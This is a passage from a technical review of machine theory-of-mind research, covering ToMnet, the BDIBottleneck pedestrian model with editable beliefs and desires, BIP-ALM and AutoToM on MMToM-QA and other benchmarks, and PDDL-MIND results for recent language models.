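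The networks reached at least 97% on the kinds of trial they had trained on. (The later paper gives over 95% for a range of end-to-end networks.) But a network trained on trials with no opponent and trials with a fully informed opponent did poorly when the opponent was uninformed or misinformed. Networks transferred well mainly between kinds of trial in which the best choice was usually a treat of the same size. Networks trained on other kinds had particular trouble when the opponent had a false belief about the small treat and no belief about the large one. In 34.5% of those trials, the opponent chose the large treat's box by accident. Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network learned shallow patterns, not how to make accurate inferences.

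The modular version still had this problem. It performed at about chance when the opponent's vision was the only part without a correct rule. But its design let the researchers locate the problem, which isn't possible from an end-to-end network's overall accuracy score. The two studies divide the trials differently and use different networks, so their scores don't show which approach generalises better.

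### A rule-bound opponent and a sparse training signal

The hand-coded system's perfect score depends on its opponent being a program, which the 2022 paper calls a puppet. The rules that predict the puppet's choice match the rules that control it. A person might forget, guess or prefer the small treat, and a robot could not look up in a grid whether something was blocking that person's view.

Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda used small networks with no memory to keep the comparisons controlled. They think that recurrent networks or transformers, which are better suited to sequences, would probably generalise better. The low scores are therefore evidence only about these networks with this training, and don't establish that learning another agent's view is hard in general. The results also cover only the best three of 20 networks, so they show what training can achieve when it goes well, not how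 often it does.

The researchers could also change the training signal. They trained the modules using only the player's own correct box as the signal, so that the player would have to learn from its own perspective. Training the opponent's modules to predict its observed choices would give them more information. In the false-belief trial, seeing the opponent go to box 4 indicates what it believes, while the player's correct choice shows only that the opponent isn't going to box 1. The researchers propose training on observed choices as a way to model the rival to simulation theory. They also warn that a module might not generalise to new trials even if the player is directly corrected by being told what the opponent had believed.

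## Learning every module from data

In Standoff, the hand-coded rules around a learned module determined what it had to compute. If designers replace every rule with a neural network, they need another way to make one part represent beliefs and another desires. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues presented the first well-known system of this kind, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They named its parts after aspects of the mind, but training determined what those parts computed.

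### ToMnet

ToMnet watches artificial agents in a small grid world. Mao and colleagues describe the set-up: 11 by 11 squares, with walls and four objects in random places. An agent gets a reward for reaching an object and a small penalty for each step. ToMnet has three networks:

- The character network reads the agent's earlier episodes and turns them into a list of numbers, the character embedding.
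- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with the character embedding, and produces a second list of numbers.
- The prediction network takes both lists and the current state of the grid. It predicts the agent's next action, which object it will take and which squares it will visit.

The researchers trained ToMnet's three modules end-to-end on the errors in its predictions, across many agents with different preferences. ToMnet therefore learns to use a new agent's past episodes to predict what that agent will do. Without any past episodes, it can only predict what agents do on average. After a few episodes in which an agent goes for the blue object, it predicts that the agent will do so again.

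The false-belief test was a grid-world version of the Sally-Anne story. An agent that could see only nearby squares preferred the blue object, but first had to visit another square. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. Agents that saw the swap changed their route, and agents that didn't see it carried on to where the blue object had been. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the blue object's new position, but it still predicted a change of route after a visible swap and little change after a hidden one.

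ToMnet had no built-in rule about seeing and knowing. However, its training data included episodes with swaps, so it could have learned that only changes close to an agent affect the agent's route. It would then pass the test without representing what the agent believes.

ToMnet also needed a lot of data. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that it took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

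### Named parts without a fixed meaning

End-to-end training doesn't determine what each number produced by the mental-state network represents. If this network scrambled its numbers and the prediction network unscrambled them, the predictions would be the same. Researchers can look for what the numbers represent after training. Rabinowitz and colleagues found, for instance, that character embeddings could separate agents by their preferred object, but they couldn't say in advance which number would represent a belief about the blue object.

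In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three internal levels called belief, desire and intention, each of which receives the output of the levels before it. On simulated walks across a campus with 3,185 locations, it predicted destinations much better than a version of ToMnet and two Bayesian models, and all three levels together did better than one or two. But the researchers acknowledge that the levels have no explicit connection to mental states, and rearranging their names would not change the loss. As described, the simulated walkers also had preferences and destinations but no beliefs that could be false, so the belief level had no examples of false beliefs to learn from.

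One solution is to train the intermediate values on labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) did this for classification. The network first predicts properties that people have named, then uses only these predictions to produce its final answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) gives examples of these properties, including whether an X-ray shows bone spurs and what colour a bird's wing is. An expert can correct a wrongly predicted property, and the network recomputes the answer. Concept whitening, which Oguntola and colleagues used, names directions inside a network but doesn't force the whole prediction to pass through them.

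### Pedestrians with known desires and beliefs

Doering and colleagues apply this idea to theory of mind in a network called BDIBottleneck, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The labels come from their simulated town, whose designers know every pedestrian's preferences and beliefs.

The six categories of destination are classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home, with four places in each. A pedestrian first picks a category at random according to their preferences, and then a place in that category that they believe is open. The desire label multiplies the two preferences together:

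d(i) = P(category of i) · P(place i | that category)

For example, someone who goes out for food on 40% of trips and normally chooses café A on half of those has a desire of 0.20 for café A. Suppose the other three food places have shares of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of the food trips. If this person comes to believe that café A is closed, these shares scale up to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the person still goes out for food on 40% of trips. They then walk to the chosen place by one of the shorter routes.

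The training data are 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians under eight patterns of belief. In one pattern they believe everything is open, and in the others they wrongly believe that three to five places are closed. The researchers kept two further patterns for testing. One is a new combination of places that pedestrians believed closed in the training data. The other includes two places, one for food and one for socialising, that no pedestrian in the training data believed closed.

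### Three encoders and one bottleneck

BDIBottleneck has three encoders, networks that each convert path coordinates into 64 numbers. The first reads ten of the pedestrian's other trips, chosen at random. The second reads five recent trips, and the third reads the part of the current path that the observer has seen.

The desire module turns the ten trips into 24 probabilities that add up to 1. The belief module uses the ten trips and the recent ones, and gives a separate probability for each place that the pedestrian thinks it is open. The researchers chose these inputs because a change of habit is a clue to belief. If someone usually goes to a gym but hasn't been there recently, they may think it is closed.

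The goal predictor then computes

P(intention) = G(d, b, h)

where d and b are the predicted desires and beliefs, and h is the encoding of the current path. It receives 24 + 24 + 64 = 112 numbers. Past trips can affect the prediction only through the 48 numbers for desires and beliefs, which is the bottleneck. The current path goes around it.

The earlier belief modules update a belief from what the person has perceived. BDIBottleneck has no record of what anyone sees. It infers beliefs from past choices and assumes that those beliefs stay fixed during a trip. Even if its input showed Anne moving the marble while Sally was out of the room, it couldn't use Sally's absence to predict her mistake.

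### The loss

The training loss is a weighted sum of three errors:

L = λ₁ · L(goal) + λ₂ · L(desire) + λ₃ · L(belief)

L(goal) = −log P(true destination)

L(desire) = Σ d(i) · log(d(i) / d̂(i))

L(belief) = −(1/24) Σ w(i) · [b(i) · log b̂(i) + (1 − b(i)) · log(1 − b̂(i))]

Values with a hat are predictions, and the others are labels. The goal error is small when the network gives the true destination a high probability. The desire error measures how far the predicted preferences are from the true ones. The belief error adds up the mistakes over the 24 places. The label b(i) is 1 if the pedestrian believes place i is open and 0 if they believe it is closed.

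False beliefs are rare, so the loss gives them extra weight. The weight w(i) is 5 for a place the pedestrian believes is closed and 1 otherwise, and λ₃ is 5 while λ₁ and λ₂ are 1. If the network assigns a 90% probability to a place being open when the pedestrian believes it is closed, the loss increases by 2.40. The opposite mistake adds 0.48. Training therefore pushes the network to mark a place as closed on fairly weak evidence. To minimize the belief error alone, the network should give "closed" more than 50% whenever the real probability is above one in six.

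The desire and belief modules also learn from the goal error, because their outputs feed the goal predictor. Training therefore pushes them both to match the labels and to help predict the destination.

### Comparing predictions with and without the bottleneck

A gain in accuracy could come from the labels rather than the bottleneck, so Doering and colleagues trained a second network, AuxContext, with the same encoders, labels and losses. It also predicts desires and beliefs, but its goal predictor takes all three encodings as direct input instead of those predictions. The table gives the percentage of trips on which each model's top prediction was the true destination, for familiar pedestrians with unseen patterns of belief.

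| Model | What it uses | 25% of path | 50% | 75% | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisitFrequency | Past destinations only | 13.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| GoalPredictor | Current path only | 12.50 | 25.83 | 40.42 | 42.50 |
| ContextGoalPredictor | All paths, no mental-state labels | 17.36 | 26.32 | 38.75 | 41.25 |
| AuxContext | All paths and labels, no bottleneck | 16.25 | 28.47 | 40.28 | 43.61 |
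| BDIBottleneck | All paths, labels and bottleneck | 19.44 | 34.38 | 47.92 | 51.87 |
| Informed Bayesian model | Past destinations and a hand-coded movement model | 24.79 | 33.96 | 48.33 | 94.38 |

With the full path, BDIBottleneck scores 51.87% and AuxContext 43.61%. For new pedestrians with unseen beliefs, the scores are 55.90% and 44.86%. But the full path ends at the destination, so an observer could score almost perfectly by checking where it stops. The networks score much lower because they average over all the points on the path, so on a path of 40 points, the last one counts for only a fortieth of the average. In the standard test, which uses familiar belief patterns, BDIBottleneck is even slightly less accurate with the full path than with 90% of it. The halfway scores, 34.38% and 28.47%, are a better comparison of how well the two networks predict someone's destination.

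The bottleneck may help because the training set is small. A goal predictor with access to the full encodings can memorise the habits of 15 people, which is harder when the encodings are compressed into 48 numbers that also have to match labels. The labels alone made little difference in the standard test, where ContextGoalPredictor and AuxContext both scored 31.53% at the halfway point.

Doering and colleagues got a different ranking in further training runs. When they trained both networks five times in the standard setting, AuxContext averaged 25.3% and BDIBottleneck 19.6%, and BDIBottleneck's results varied more between runs. When they trained both on data with more false beliefs, AuxContext scored 30.2% and BDIBottleneck 30.5%. These scores are lower than those in the main comparison and may not be directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the bottleneck reliably improves accuracy.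 The researchers claim only that BDIBottleneck is competitive and that its desires and beliefs can be edited.

The informed Bayesian model reaches about 94% with the full path because its assumptions about movement are nearly correct. Its prior for each destination is based on how often the pedestrian has visited that place. It multiplies this prior by the noisy-rational probability of each step, where a step's value is the negative of the remaining distance to the goal. The simulator makes people walk by nearly the shortest route, so by the end of the path usually only one destination fits. The networks have to learn from the data how people walk.

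In the standard test, BDIBottleneck scores slightly higher than the Bayesian model in the middle of the path, where several destinations are still plausible. It scores 31.74% against 30.21% at 40% of the path, 36.32% against 34.79% at the halfway point, and 40.62% against 38.12% at 60%. The halfway lead is about seven trips out of 480. With new pedestrians, the Bayesian model leads at the halfway point, 40.4% to 36.11%.

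Doering and colleagues treat the Bayesian model as an approximate upper limit, but as they describe it, the model has no variable for beliefs, unlike the original model from the food-truck experiments. A Bayesian observer that also inferred which places the pedestrian believed were closed might do better than either.

### How many false beliefs the network finds

The belief module gets 76.1% of its entries right on the validation trips, which the researchers used to monitor training. Pedestrians believe only about 13.5% of places are closed, so a module that marked every place as open would get 86.5% right but never find a false belief. The researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of "closed" predictions that are correct with the share of false beliefs that the module finds. BDIBottleneck scores 33.3%, compared with 0% for marking everything open and about 24% for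 marking everything closed, so the module has learned only a little about false beliefs.

Five recent trips can't reveal many of these beliefs. Take a place that someone normally visits on 20% of trips. Even if they know it is open, there is a 33% chance that they won't go there in five trips. If the observer starts with a 13.5% probability that the person believes it is closed, five trips without a visit raise this to only 32%. For a place the person visits on 4% of trips, the probability rises to about 16%. The extra weight on false beliefs favors marking the first place as closed, although the person probably believes it is open.

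The score also fell during training, from a peak of 40.4% to 33.3% in the version the researchers kept, which they chose because it predicted goals best. They attribute the fall to the growing influence of the goal error, which made the module somewhat less accurate about false beliefs.

The module's F1 score is 39.0% on the test trips and rises to 52.4% with data in which pedestrians believe more places are closed. Doering and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the low score comes largely from the shortage of false beliefs. But false beliefs are also easier to find when they are common. With 29.8% of places believed closed, marking every place as believed closed would score 46%, so the module's lead over this crude guess falls from about 15 percentage points to about 7. The additional false beliefs may have made the task easier without making the module much better at it.

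A further check suggests that the module does not use habits as intended. If it detects when people stop going to their usual places, it should infer beliefs most accurately for places they have often visited. But the researchers found that accuracy did not improve steadily with the number of past visits.

### Editing a desire

Researchers can edit a predicted desire or belief without running the encoders again. To test the effect of desires, Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's predicted preferences with those of someone who wanted a particular category of destination, such as food. They left the predicted beliefs and the first half of the current path unchanged, and measured how much the probability of destinations in that category rose.

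There were two kinds of replacement preference. The first was the average of the network's own predictions for trips in the target category. With familiar pedestrians, it raised the probability of that category by about 15 percentage points on average. The second was handmade, dividing the whole preference equally among the category's four places, and it raised the probability by 34 points. With new pedestrians, the increases were about 14 and 33 points. Depending on the test, the increase was statistically significant for 27 to 30 of the 30 possible changes from one category to another.

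These shifts are large and in the right direction, but incomplete. In the simulator, someone whose preferences were all for food would never go anywhere else unless they thought all four food places were closed. The network still gives other categories some probability, perhaps because the current path already points towards them.

### Editing a belief

For beliefs, the researchers used trips to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places. They changed the belief about the true destination to "closed" and the beliefs about the other three places in its category to "open", and changed nothing else. The table gives the average change in probability, in percentage points, at the halfway point.

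| Pedestrians | Trips | True destination, now believed closed | The three alternatives together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 206 | −1.47 | +0.61 |
| New | 237 | −2.40 | +0.55 |

These effects are very small. A simulated pedestrian never sets out for a place they believe is closed, so the probability of the true destination should fall to zero. If it was 20% before the edit, the average drop would leave it at about 18%. Only part of the lost probability goes to alternatives in the same category, even though a simulated pedestrian who wants food and can't use one café chooses another food place.

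The trips also come from only 15 pedestrians in each group. When the researchers averaged the results for each person first, the drop for new pedestrians remained significant (p = 0.0006), but the drop for familiar pedestrians narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The gain for the alternatives was not significant in either group.

One reason for the small effect is that the current path bypasses the bottleneck. By the halfway point, the path already shows the pedestrian walking towards the place that the edit marks as closed. For familiar pedestrians, the drop is larger after a quarter of the path (2.0 points) and smaller after three quarters (1.0), as this explanation predicts. But for new pedestrians, it stays between 2.3 and 2.6 points throughout. *Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a side channel from the input to the answer prevents anyone from changing a single concept in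 isolation. All of AuxContext's inputs have such a channel, and the current path still has one in BDIBottleneck.

The goal predictor also doesn't rely much on beliefs. Shuffling the predicted beliefs changed its output by a KL divergence of about 0.002, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 53% chance. When the researchers removed the belief module and the recent trips, the network's accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full version's, and was slightly higher at several points on the path. The network did much worse without the desire module.

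Doering and colleagues reply that the belief module is meant to let a user ask what a pedestrian would do if they thought a place was closed. The smaller network can't do this. But if an assistant used the network with the belief module to decide whether to tell someone about a closure, the network would predict that the news hardly matters, when in the simulator it would change the person's destination.

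### Checking edits against what the pedestrian would do

For the earlier edits, the researchers checked that the probabilities moved in the expected direction. In a stricter test, they made the same change to the simulated pedestrian's mind and used the simulator to generate a new destination. They then compared this destination with the edited network's prediction at the halfway point.

| Data | Edit | First choice matches the simulator | Simulator's choice is in the top five |
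|---|---|---|---|
| Few false beliefs | Desire | 9.0–9.5% | 33–36% |
| Few false beliefs | Belief | 8.2–8.9% | 35–37% |
| Many false beliefs | Desire | 18.1–21.5% | 43–47% |
| Many false beliefs | Belief | 6.4–7.7% | 35–37% |

Each range covers familiar and new pedestrians. Picking five of the 24 places at random would include the simulator's choice 21% of the time, and the top-five results were also significantly better than a comparison with shuffled destinations. An exact match is hard because the simulator chooses at random, but after a belief edit, a pedestrian who still wants the same category has only three places left to choose from. Someone who knew the category and guessed among those three would be right about a third of the time, several times as often as the network.

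The same test gives another reason to doubt the belief edits. With few false beliefs in the data, marking the original destination as closed raised its probability by 0.16 points for familiar pedestrians and 0.10 for new ones. In the earlier test, this edit had lowered the probability by 1.5 to 2.4 points, but only on trips to people's favourite places. The desire edits lowered the probability of the original destination in every condition, by up to 7 points.

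The researchers also left the network unedited and had the simulator generate a whole new walk by the pedestrian with the changed mind. After the first half of this walk, the network's first choice was correct 10% to 18% of the time, and the new destination was in its top five 46% to 59% of the time. The network is therefore better at including the new destination among several candidates when its input shows the person walking there than when the change is made by an edit. Doering and colleagues describe all these results as evidence of consistency under controlled conditions, and don't claim that the network can predict in general what people would do if their minds were different.

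### Extra information in a labelled value

A value trained on labels may still carry information beyond what it is named for. The belief module might output 0.62 instead of 0.60 for a gym because the pedestrian is a keen student, and the goal predictor could learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), it can make a network behave erratically when someone edits a value, because the edit also removes the extra information. In image classifiers, Margeloiu found that concepts trained on labels did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

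*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that leakage is more likely when the labelled concepts don't fully describe the task. In the simulated town they do describe it fully, apart from chance, because pedestrians choose destinations based only on their desires and beliefs. Real people also go where their friends are going or where they have appointments, so a network trained on their movements would be more likely to encode such information in the values for desire and belief.

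*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a network with leakage can remain both accurate and editable if the edit doesn't overwrite the numbers that carry the leaked information. BDIBottleneck's desire edit replaces all 24 numbers at once, so it would erase any leaked information they held.

### Labels outside the simulation

The larger obstacle is that nobody has labels for what real pedestrians believe. The network needs these labels only in training, but it can't learn its named parts without them. Intentions are easier to label in some settings. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses labels from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to train a network to recognise predefined intentions such as picking up an onion.

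For real journeys, Doering and colleagues suggest estimating desires from the places people have visited, grouped by location and type of activity. This would mix desire with belief, since someone who never visits a café may dislike it or may think it has closed. They consider beliefs harder to estimate, but suggest looking at changes in behaviour after public announcements. If people change their route only after a transport operator announces a disruption, the timing is evidence of when they learned about it. The evidence for any one person would be weak, but researchers could combine data from many people to train the belief module.

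Such announcements could also test the edits. Researchers could mark a station as closed in the network's beliefs and check whether its predictions change the way passengers' journeys did after the announcement. The current network would need changes first, because its outputs cover a fixed list of 24 places and it can't revise a belief during a trip.

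## Language models as components of mental-state inference

BDIBottleneck learned how people behave from 2,040 simulated trips. A language model has already learned a great deal about people from text, so it can estimate how likely someone who wants milk is to open the fridge. It could therefore serve as the actor's planner, the part of inverse planning that needs the most computation. An early example is BIP-ALM ("Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models"), which Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the *MMToM-QA* benchmark.

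The benchmark has 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people searching a flat for everyday objects. Each question comes with a video clip, a written description of the flat and the person's actions, and two possible answers. Half the questions are about what the person believes, and half are about what they are looking for. Answering often requires both the video and the text. For example, the text may list what is inside a closed microwave, while only the video shows that the person has just walked past a wine glass.

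### How BIP-ALM scores a hypothesis

BIP-ALM first converts the video and text into symbols. GPT-4 translates the text into statements such as In(apple, fridge) and actions such as "walk towards kitchen". A vision program builds a three-dimensional map of each frame and lists which objects are inside or close to others. If the video and text conflict, the system keeps the statement from the text. It also converts each of the two possible answers into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief.

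Hand-coded rules then track the person's belief as a list of places where the person might think the object is. The list starts with every possible place. The person can see everything in their room except what is inside closed containers, so the rules cross off each place where the person would have seen the object if it had been there.

The language model takes the place of the actor's planner. Its prompt contains a goal, the state of the flat and the list of possible places, and it returns the probability that the next action is the one the person took. The score for a hypothesis is

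score(z, b) = P(a(t) | b, z) · P(b | b̂(t−1), s(t)) · Π P(a(τ) | b̂(τ), z)

where z is the goal, b is the belief at the latest step t, a(t) is the latest action and s(t) is the state. The rules supply b̂, the estimated belief at earlier steps, and the product runs over all the earlier actions a(τ). BIP-ALM computes this score for both hypotheses and chooses the higher one. A language model tends to give long phrases a low probability, but this matters little here because the same action appears in both scores.

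In one of the questions, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it. The task is to infer whether she is looking for a salmon or a plate. Before she opens the oven, either could be inside. Once it is open, the rules remove the oven from her possible locations for the salmon but keep it for the plate. Closing the oven empty-handed therefore makes sense if she wants the salmon, but not if she wants the plate. Over the two actions, the language model's probabilities favour the salmon by a factor of 1.32. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the salmon now has a probability of 57%.

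This answer is correct, but most people would be much more confident in it. The benchmark result depends only on which answer scores higher, so 57% gets the same credit as 99%. An assistant deciding whether to fetch the salmon would need a better estimate.

The figure is low partly because the first action counted in favour of the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues explain that the model assigned a higher probability to Karen opening the oven if she wanted a plate, because there was a plate inside. But Karen couldn't have known that. The prompt includes both the true state of the kitchen and her belief, so the observer's knowledge can influence the prediction of her actions.

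Belief questions need an extra step because BIP-ALM has to represent the belief that something is not in a place. In one example, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that holds only cupcakes and a plate. To test whether she thinks there is a glass inside, BIP-ALM removes the microwave from her list of possible locations and estimates how likely she would then be to open it. It compares this with how likely she would be to open it if other places were removed instead. Opening the microwave is 1.82 times as likely if she thinks the glass is there, so BIP-ALM correctly infers that she falsely believes it is. GPT-4 chose the wrong answer.

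### Results in 2024

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Who answers | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where there is video) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 75.3 | 71.7 | 59.7 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4V scored below chance because it made the same mistakes repeatedly. With video and text, it got 94% of questions right when the object was in the container the person was about to open, and 13% when it was not. It seems to have answered based on where the object was rather than what the person could know. When a person opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V got only 4% right, perhaps because it treated the objects inside as the only possible goals. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 88%, 68% and 72% on the same three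 types of question. It may have scored lower on false beliefs because its prompt included the true state.

The language models inside BIP-ALM were much smaller than GPT-4, with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned them on 20,000 examples from 1,000 additional simulated videos, for which the simulator supplied the true goals and beliefs. Without fine-tuning, BIP-ALM scored 65.3% with GPT-J and 59.7% with LLaMA 2. Its structure was therefore enough to beat GPT-4V, and fine-tuning added another 10 to 17 points.

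Fine-tuning might also have helped a model without the structure. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a video model of this kind, and it still scored only 47.5%. But its training examples described rooms and actions, not goals or beliefs, so the result isn't a fair test of how much the structure contributes.

The simulated people in the test videos also plan the same way as those in the training videos. To check that BIP-ALM had not just learned their habits, the researchers recorded three people controlling the characters in two new flats. On 120 questions about these recordings, BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0% and GPT-4V scored 48.9%. This is encouraging, but three people are too few to represent the many ways people search a kitchen.

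The belief questions have their own weakness, because a program could get all 300 right with two rules, without tracking what anyone has seen. In the correct answers, someone about to open a container always thinks the object is inside, and someone who has passed a container and not gone back always thinks it isn't.

In these experiments, the vision module also received the true outlines of the objects and the person's true pose from the simulator, so the scores don't show how well it would perform on footage from a real kitchen.

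IntentVLM, a system from 2026, also starts from video. It pairs inverse prediction (from movements to an intention) with forward prediction (from an intention to movements), so a designer can test one against the other. For example, if someone reaches across a table and the inferred intention is to take the salt, the forward prediction is that the hand will close on the salt. If the hand moves on to the pepper, the inference was probably wrong.

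### AutoToM chooses the mental states to model

BIP-ALM uses a fixed model in which every question involves one person, one goal and a belief about one object. It scored only 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about several people interacting. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to choose which mental states to include for each question, propose possible values for each state and estimate the probabilities that connect them.

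AutoToM answers a question in these steps:

1. The language model reads the story and lists the states, actions and remarks in order. It also identifies whose mind the question is about.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental states that could answer the question, using only the last step of the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each mental state and discards the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates each probability in the chain, such as how likely the person is to have seen something or to act in a certain way given a belief and a goal. The program combines these by Bayes' rule, as in the food-truck model.
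5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state. If that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier step of the story and repeats the process.

The program can add a goal, a belief, an observation or an "interactive state", which includes what another person believes. It needs interactive states for questions such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

To decide whether to continue, AutoToM gives each model a utility:

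U = −H − α · n

The entropy of the answer, H = −Σ p · log p, is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. There are n hidden mental states, and each adds a penalty of α. A model with more mental states is worth using only if it reduces H by more than the penalty it adds.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to make a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model includes only her observations and beliefs. This model doesn't determine whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for including two mental states is 0.04, which gives a utility of −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her goal and takes her action into account.

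Someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged. Suppose the language model gives her use of the roses a probability of 0.9 if she believes they are fresh and 0.1 if she doesn't. The answer "fresh" then has a probability of 0.90, and the entropy falls to 0.325. With a penalty of 0.06 for three mental states, the utility is −0.385, and AutoToM accepts the answer.

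The threshold in this example is easy to meet. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.693, so with three hidden mental states a two-way answer passes once its probability reaches about 67%. Entropy measures how certain an answer is, not whether it is correct. If the language model confuses Kavya's belief with the facts and gives "damaged" a probability of 0.95, AutoToM will stop without gathering the evidence that would correct the error.

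### Scores, ablations and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as its language model. ToMi has short stories like Sally and Anne's, BigToM has more varied everyday stories, and Hi-ToM has questions about what people believe about other people's beliefs. The table gives the percentages from the first version of the paper. SimToM is a prompting method that has the language model first pick out what the character knows.

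| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o with SimToM | 79.9 | 77.5 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| AutoToM with hand-specified models | 88.8 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 |

The gain over GPT-4o is over 30 points on the long household searches of MMToM-QA, but less than 5 on the everyday stories of BigToM. Choosing the mental states automatically lowers the score by less than 2 points on average compared with having researchers choose them.

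The version of AutoToM that Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It averages 82.43%, against 73.94% for o3-mini, according to a summary on the website Papernotes.

The ablations show why fitting the model to the question helps. A version that always included a full set of beliefs, observations and goals did well on MMToM-QA, where all of these matter, but did worse elsewhere and used much more computation. Using only the last step of each story lost important information. Using every step took more computation and also reduced accuracy, perhaps because irrelevant events affected the language model's output.

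Without discarding unlikely values, AutoToM had similar accuracy but used 53% more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Suppose there are three possibilities each for what a person saw, believes and wants. The language model has to estimate 3 probabilities for the observations, 9 for the beliefs given those observations and 9 for the action given each belief and goal, or 21 in all. Discarding one observation and one belief reduces the total to 2 + 4 + 6 = 12.

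AutoToM needs many calls to a language model, while direct prompting needs one. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, prompting is fast and easy to set up but its reasoning is opaque, whereas explicit inference is slower but leaves steps that people can trace. For example, a designer can see that AutoToM gave Kavya a 50% chance of noticing the damage and check whether that was reasonable. AutoToM still makes mistakes at each stage. It sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or fails to add a mental state that matters.

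### Does the structure still help newer models?

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested newer language models with a different kind of structure. In their system, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates the story into a starting state and a list of actions in a planning language, and an ordinary program then carries out the actions. The system has no explicit Bayesian inference.

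The program uses handwritten rules for seven actions, including opening a container, picking something up and telling someone something. Each rule gives an action's conditions and effects, including what each person has seen or heard. The program ignores any action whose conditions don't hold. The language model then answers the question from the resulting record, reasoning step by step. The whole process takes three calls to the model.

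The table compares this with step-by-step reasoning from the original story on MMToM-QA.

| Language model | Method | Belief questions | Goal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Alone | 70.6 | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| Kimi K2 | With PDDL-MIND | 80.3 | 68.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | Alone | 85.3 | 43.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | With PDDL-MIND | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alone | 93.3 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
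| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With PDDL-MIND | 92.7 | 89.0 | 90.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer needed help with the belief questions, but on goals it did little better than guessing until it had the record. To work out what someone is looking for, it helps to know what they saw in each container and left there, and the record lists this. (The overall figures exaggerate the gain slightly. The scores for models alone seem to give goal questions more weight, and with equal weights Claude's would be 72.4.)

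Having the program execute the actions matters, as well as translating them. GPT-4o scored 77.4% when it received the translated actions but no record of their effects, and 74.9% when it had to write the rules for the actions itself. DWM, a method in which the language model itself tracks changes in the world, scored 36.0% with GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, well below GPT-4o alone, but it helped GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM.

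Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test reading comprehension and event tracking rather than reasoning about minds. AutoToM's gains may therefore come partly from having an organised list of events. GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND scored above the 83.0% that Yi and colleagues quote for AutoToM, but the two systems prepare the stories differently, so the comparison doesn't show that Bayesian inference is useless.

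The remaining errors suggest that inverse planning could still help. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers by GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND, from MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the language model had labelled a kitchen cabinet as a location, so the program rejected the action of opening it and recorded nothing after that. In the other 27, the record was correct, but the language model reasoned badly from it. For example, a woman saw chips in the microwave and left them there, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. An inverse planner would give a low probability to her leaving the chips if she wanted them, so it would favour a different goal.

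Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, and it is unclear how the strongest models of 2026 would do on MMToM-QA without added structure. The closest evidence comes from FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, which isn't one of AutoToM's five. The LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on FANToM's strictest measure, which requires a model to answer every question about a scenario correctly. GPT-4 had the highest score in 2023, at 12.3%, whereas GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The post gives 87.5% for people on this measure. Yi and colleagues take 87.5% to be people's average per question and report a noticeably lower human score on the strict measure, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than the post suggests.

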